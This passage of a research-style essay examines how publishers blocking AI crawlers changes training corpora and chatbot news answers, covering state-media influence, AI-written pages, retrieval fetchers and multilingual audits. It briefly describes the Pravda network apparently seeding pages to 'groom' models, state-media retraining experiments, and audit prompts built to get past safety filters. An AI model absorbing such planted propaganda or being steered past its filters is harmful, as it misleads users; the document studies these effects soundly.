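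Matching a model to the majority view also raises a moral objection, because that view may be harsh on a minority. For example, models differ from religious or conservative respondents on some questions about gay rights, where most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. To match those respondents more closely, a company would have to make its model less supportive of equal rights. Kazemi and colleagues ask whether a model should reproduce such values at all, and who would decide. They propose an internationally agreed minimum standard, with room for local differences above it.

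One reply to the first objection is to match the full spread of opinion in a country instead of its average, as Rystrøm and colleagues do. If half of all Brazilians strongly favour a policy and half strongly oppose it, a model that always answers "neutral" matches the average but nobody's actual opinion. Matching the spread works for simulating a survey, but a user who asks one question gets one answer. A chatbot that randomly supported the policy for half its users and opposed it for the other half would match the country's spread of opinion without giving any user a useful answer.

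Another proposal is to tailor answers to each user. This currently works poorly. When users named their country in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, the models' answers changed noticeably but came only slightly closer to the survey results, and one model's answers moved further away. Tailoring also risks stereotyping, as in the exaggerated answers about Russians and sex outside marriage. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) describes a trade-off in which models lose diversity as they come closer to a culture's typical values. A chatbot that guesses a user's opinions and repeats them also gives the user little reason to reconsider them.

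A more modest aim would avoid most of these problems. On a question that divides Brazilians, a chatbot could set out the main positions in the terms their supporters use and leave the choice to the user. The company would not need a national average or have to adopt the majority's view of a minority. It would need text in which Brazilians argue with one another, and much of that text is in the newspapers that ANJ has urged to block AI crawlers. A survey score cannot measure whether the chatbot succeeds, but Brazilians on each side could judge whether it had stated their case fairly.

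## What stays open, and what chatbots tell users in other languages

When newspapers close their sites to crawlers, a corpus builder who wants the same number of tokens has to take more of them from sites that stay open. Unreliable news sites, government media and pages written by chatbots could then make up a larger share of the corpus, and could also turn up more often when a chatbot searches the web for an answer. Most of the evidence about which sites stay open comes from English, while the tests of chatbots' answers cover more languages.

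### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?*, by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets' accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a robots.txt file in 2025, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones disallowed at least one AI crawler. In September 2023 the figures were 23% and 4.6%, so the gap grew from about 18 percentage points to about 51 in less than two years.

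*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, found a gap about as wide, with 55.4% of highly factual outlets blocking GPTBot compared with 3.7% of the least factual. Only 8.4% of outlets with mixed ratings blocked it. Politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot far more often (58.0%) than right-leaning ones (4.1%). These ratings also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the result does not independently confirm the first one.

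The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller at the network level. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. With an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names, only one had matching rules in its robots.txt file, so hosting companies' settings may explain many of these blocks. Among the world's 10,000 most popular domains, four of the 14 misinformation sites that the team could check disallowed an AI crawler, a much higher rate than for misinformation sites in general.

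Neither result covers much beyond English. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured political leaning by audience, but they used links that registered American voters had shared on Twitter. In Brazil, the gap across all news sites must be smaller than in English, because only 7.2% of them blocked an AI crawler. Even if every blocking site was reputable and only half of all sites were, 14.4% of reputable sites would be closed. Among the largest Brazilian outlets, the gap could still be as wide as in English.

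It is less certain that the gap has changed training text. The highly factual share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025, but publishers only began to block AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023, so part of the fall may have come earlier. Over the same period, the share of tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise. They also looked for a decline in educational quality and found none. The average share of FineWeb's tokens that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu was 8.3% before 2022 and has been 9.7% since then.

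A decline could still come later. More than 20% of the sampled FineWeb-Edu tokens from before 2024 came from pages that had blocked CCBot by August 2025. This is well above the 8% that the Apertus team removed, probably in part because the sample covered only popular sites and was checked against later robots.txt files.

### State media

Governments want people to read their news, so they usually publish it without a paywall. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They divided the outlets into those whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT, and those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

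Multiplying these percentages by state media's share of all pages suggests that the rise to 93% does not reflect a flood of propaganda.

| Share of all pages in the English crawls | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus hardly grew, while independent broadcasters nearly disappeared from it. Most of the broadcasters' decline came after mid-2024, when their page count fell several-fold and that of controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the broadcasters' decline to publishers opting out. They inferred this from page counts, but it fits what *Is Misinformation More Open?* found about reputable news sites.

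Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, which somewhat exaggerates the shift. The American agency that runs Voice of America, a very large source of English pages, only moved from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

This dataset can't show whether the same thing has happened in other languages, because its non-English part ends in mid-2024, just before the sharpest change in English. It does show which languages could be affected most. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. They also supply 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, 6.8% in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent public broadcasters. The Gaelic pages presumably come mainly from the BBC, which is on Common Crawl's list of legal opt-outs. Anyone who applied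 that list could lose about one Gaelic page in 16 because of one organisation's decision.

Spanish is much less exposed. Spain's state outlets supply about 1.2 million non-English pages, some of them probably in Catalan or other languages. That total equals less than 0.3% of the Spanish documents in FineWeb-2.

### AI-written and translated pages

Chatbots now write or edit a sizable share of the text that crawlers can still collect. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection programs on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from January 2019 to August 2026. In the final month, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, and this gap hardly changed when the team compared pages of similar length, domain type and position in the web's network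 of links. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the share rose by 10.8 percentage points a year in English and 4.8 in other languages.

Detectors make mistakes, so the team corrected their results. If p is the true share of AI pages, the basic relation is

share flagged = sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Sensitivity is the share of AI pages that the detector catches. Suppose it flags 10% of pages in each of two languages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages in both. If it catches 80% of AI pages in the first language, about 10% of that language's pages are AI-written. If it catches only 50% in the second, the share is about 17%. Each estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers know the detector's sensitivity in that language. They used two detectors for English but only one for other languages, because the second caught just 15% of AI text in them. The 17.0%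 figure is also an average across all non-English languages, so the true share in Portuguese or Basque could be quite different.

Closure itself can raise the measured share of AI-written pages. If 30 of the 100 pages in an English corpus are AI-written, and ten human-written pages disappear because their sites block CCBot, the AI share rises from 30% to 33%. This effect is too small to explain the gap of almost 16 points between English and other languages. A Portuguese corpus probably still contains a larger proportion of human writing than an English one, though a smaller proportion than it did three years ago.

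AI text has also spread fastest where sites are least likely to block crawlers. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the best-linked sites. The poorly linked sites are mostly those of small businesses and local organisations, along with personal pages. A builder who replaces a newspaper that blocks crawlers with pages from these sites will therefore collect more AI text, and won't be able to see the change in the total number of tokens.

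Smaller languages have an older problem with machine translation. A hotel chain that translates its site into 40 languages adds roughly as many pages in Galician as in Spanish. FineWeb-2 has about 175 times as many Spanish documents as Galician ones, so the translated pages make up a much larger share of the Galician text. Detectors built to recognise chatbots' style may also miss text from older translation programs. If Galician newspapers closed, the translated share of the remaining text would rise even if nobody published another translated page.

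### Effects of training text on answers

Researchers can separate the effects of training text from those of live retrieval by changing the training text of a model that has no web access. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 2, an older Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They gave it extra training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. They then compared its answers about China's leaders and institutions with those of the original model.

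After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The effect was weaker in other languages, though stronger in those that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, than in the rest. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than the same documents would in ordinary training.

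Commercial models have learned from this kind of text too. When the team gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. Removing official websites from a corpus would leave most of this text in place, because only 12% of the matching documents in a large public corpus came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread through copying. Builders can filter by subject instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes such a filter for Russian text. Its rationale is that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on certain topics, so the remaining pages on those topics mostly reflect the state's position.

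Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. Brazil qualified because most Portuguese speakers live there, but Portugal, Spain and Mexico did not. The team asked commercial models political questions about each country in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its government than the English answer. Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tendency in newer models, across 38 countries.

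The comparison between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference, since countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways. Together with the training experiment, though, it makes it likely that training text affects what chatbots say. This matters for web closure because opt-outs by independent newspapers, like censorship, remove critical reporting and leave official text in place. The experiment added official text rather than removing independent text, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a wave of opt-outs. That effect would probably be small in a country with many independent outlets and little state media online.

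### Effects of live retrieval

Asking for today's headlines tests only live retrieval, since a model cannot have learned them in training. For the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, Marina Adami asked ChatGPT in autumn 2023 for the latest headlines from 24 leading news brands in five countries. In Brazil, it listed headlines from Globo News, O Globo and Jovem Pan News, which did not block OpenAI's crawlers. It could not open UOL or Record News, which both disallowed GPTBot.

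The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. ChatGPT also gave headlines from three French and South African sites that blocked both of OpenAI's crawlers, although two of them became unavailable within weeks. It could not read MSN, which had no block. Adami stresses that this was a small test and not academic research. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because a robots.txt rule no longer has the effect it seemed to have on UOL.

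Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) put pages with unique codes on their own sites, asked AI services about them and recorded every request. OpenAI's and xAI's live fetchers never requested robots.txt, while Anthropic's almost always did. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the team saw no violations, but OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers could not have followed rules they didn't read. Liu and colleagues' result for ChatGPT-User therefore seems to be out of date.

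A network block can still stop ChatGPT's fetcher, which identifies itself by name, but xAI's fetcher is harder to stop. It used the names of ordinary browsers and sent requests from thousands of addresses, so a filter that looks for declared crawlers will miss it.

An open page does not guarantee a correct answer either. None of the services read text that appears only after a script runs, and xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused stored copies for anywhere from half an hour to a day or more. If the invented Recife newspaper corrected the bus fare in the morning, someone who asked a chatbot at lunchtime might still get the old fare.

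Li and colleagues tested how the choice of retrieved pages changes a model's answers. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. They changed only the documents each model received, so any difference came from retrieval. In seven of eight set-ups, adding Wikipedia articles made the models' English answers agree more often with Wikipedia's own account of who controls a territory. Adding state media reduced agreement in eight of 16 set-ups and increased it in only two.

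The models' answers differed most between languages when each model read only English-language outlets from the country whose language the question was in. When a model received articles from all the countries that claimed a territory, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia. These results come from older models and from questions chosen because governments disagree about them. They suggest that a chatbot is most vulnerable when nearly all the pages it can open come from one side. Chatbots could come closer to that situation in a language if its independent outlets adopted network blocks while its government's sites stayed open.

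### Audits of chatbots in several languages

Most tests of ordinary chatbots leave web search on, as most users do. These tests show what a user sees, but not whether a mistake came from training text or from a retrieved page.

The largest study is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers, regardless of language or region, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* by DW, one of the broadcasters. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that about 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems, and that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing.

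The EBU (2025) concluded that the problems were not specific to any language, market or assistant, which counts against the idea that chatbots report the news well in English and badly elsewhere. Public broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots compete with them for readers. The broadcasters' languages are also mostly European ones with plenty of text. The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly but does not seem to have published a second round.

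NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found larger differences between languages. It tested ten chatbots in seven languages and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a false claim or gave no information.

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

NewsGuard blames the chatbots' reliance on weaker sources and state-controlled accounts in Russian and Chinese. That may be right, but the audit can't confirm it, and the failure rate also counts refusals, which don't mislead users. The unrounded percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language. If so, the margin of error on the difference between two languages is about plus or minus eight points. The five-point gap between Spanish and English could then be due to chance, but the 12-point gap for Russian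 is probably real. French and Italian did better than English, so having less text than English does not by itself make a language's answers worse.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the invasion of Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and looked for Russian state media in the answers. Russian state-attributed content appeared in 18% of them, as MediaConnect's *Talking Points* reports. According to ISD, the language of the question made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each for French and German, which leaves about 12 for English. The Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian results were mostly in English, so the propaganda shown to people asking in Spanish came mostly from outside the Spanish-language web. More open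 Spanish newspapers might have helped, but only if the chatbots had used them instead of English pages.

Much of the alarm about propaganda in chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites in many languages. Critics suspect that its operators are "grooming" models by filling the web with text for crawlers to collect. Writing for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

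*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found a much lower rate of false claims than NewsGuard did. In April 2025, researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for counting some answers as repeating a false claim when they had flagged it as false.

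All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts or from the team's own prompts about very specific claims. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The team therefore attributes the citations to *data voids*, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. This suggests that the citations came from live retrieval, but the team did not repeat the prompts with search turned off and could not rule out other causes.

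All 13 prompts were in English, the language with the most reliable pages. Data voids should be more common in smaller languages, so 5% may be too low for them. The network also reaches beyond English. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including Spanish, Uzbek and Belarusian, though almost four-fifths were in Russian and Ukrainian. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media monitor, says the network aims its Spanish pages at Latin America as well as Spain. Such links and pages are only an opportunity for influence, and counting them doesn't measure what chatbots tell people in those languages.

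Portuguese is not among NewsGuard's seven languages or ISD's five. A useful audit in Portuguese would test each question twice, once with search off and once with it on. If a false claim appeared both times, the likelier source would be training text. A claim that appeared only with search on would more likely come from the retrieved pages. The auditors could then check whether a Brazilian newspaper or fact-checker had published a correction that the chatbot could not open. A network block on that page would alone have created a data void, and the false claim might be the only account the chatbot could find.
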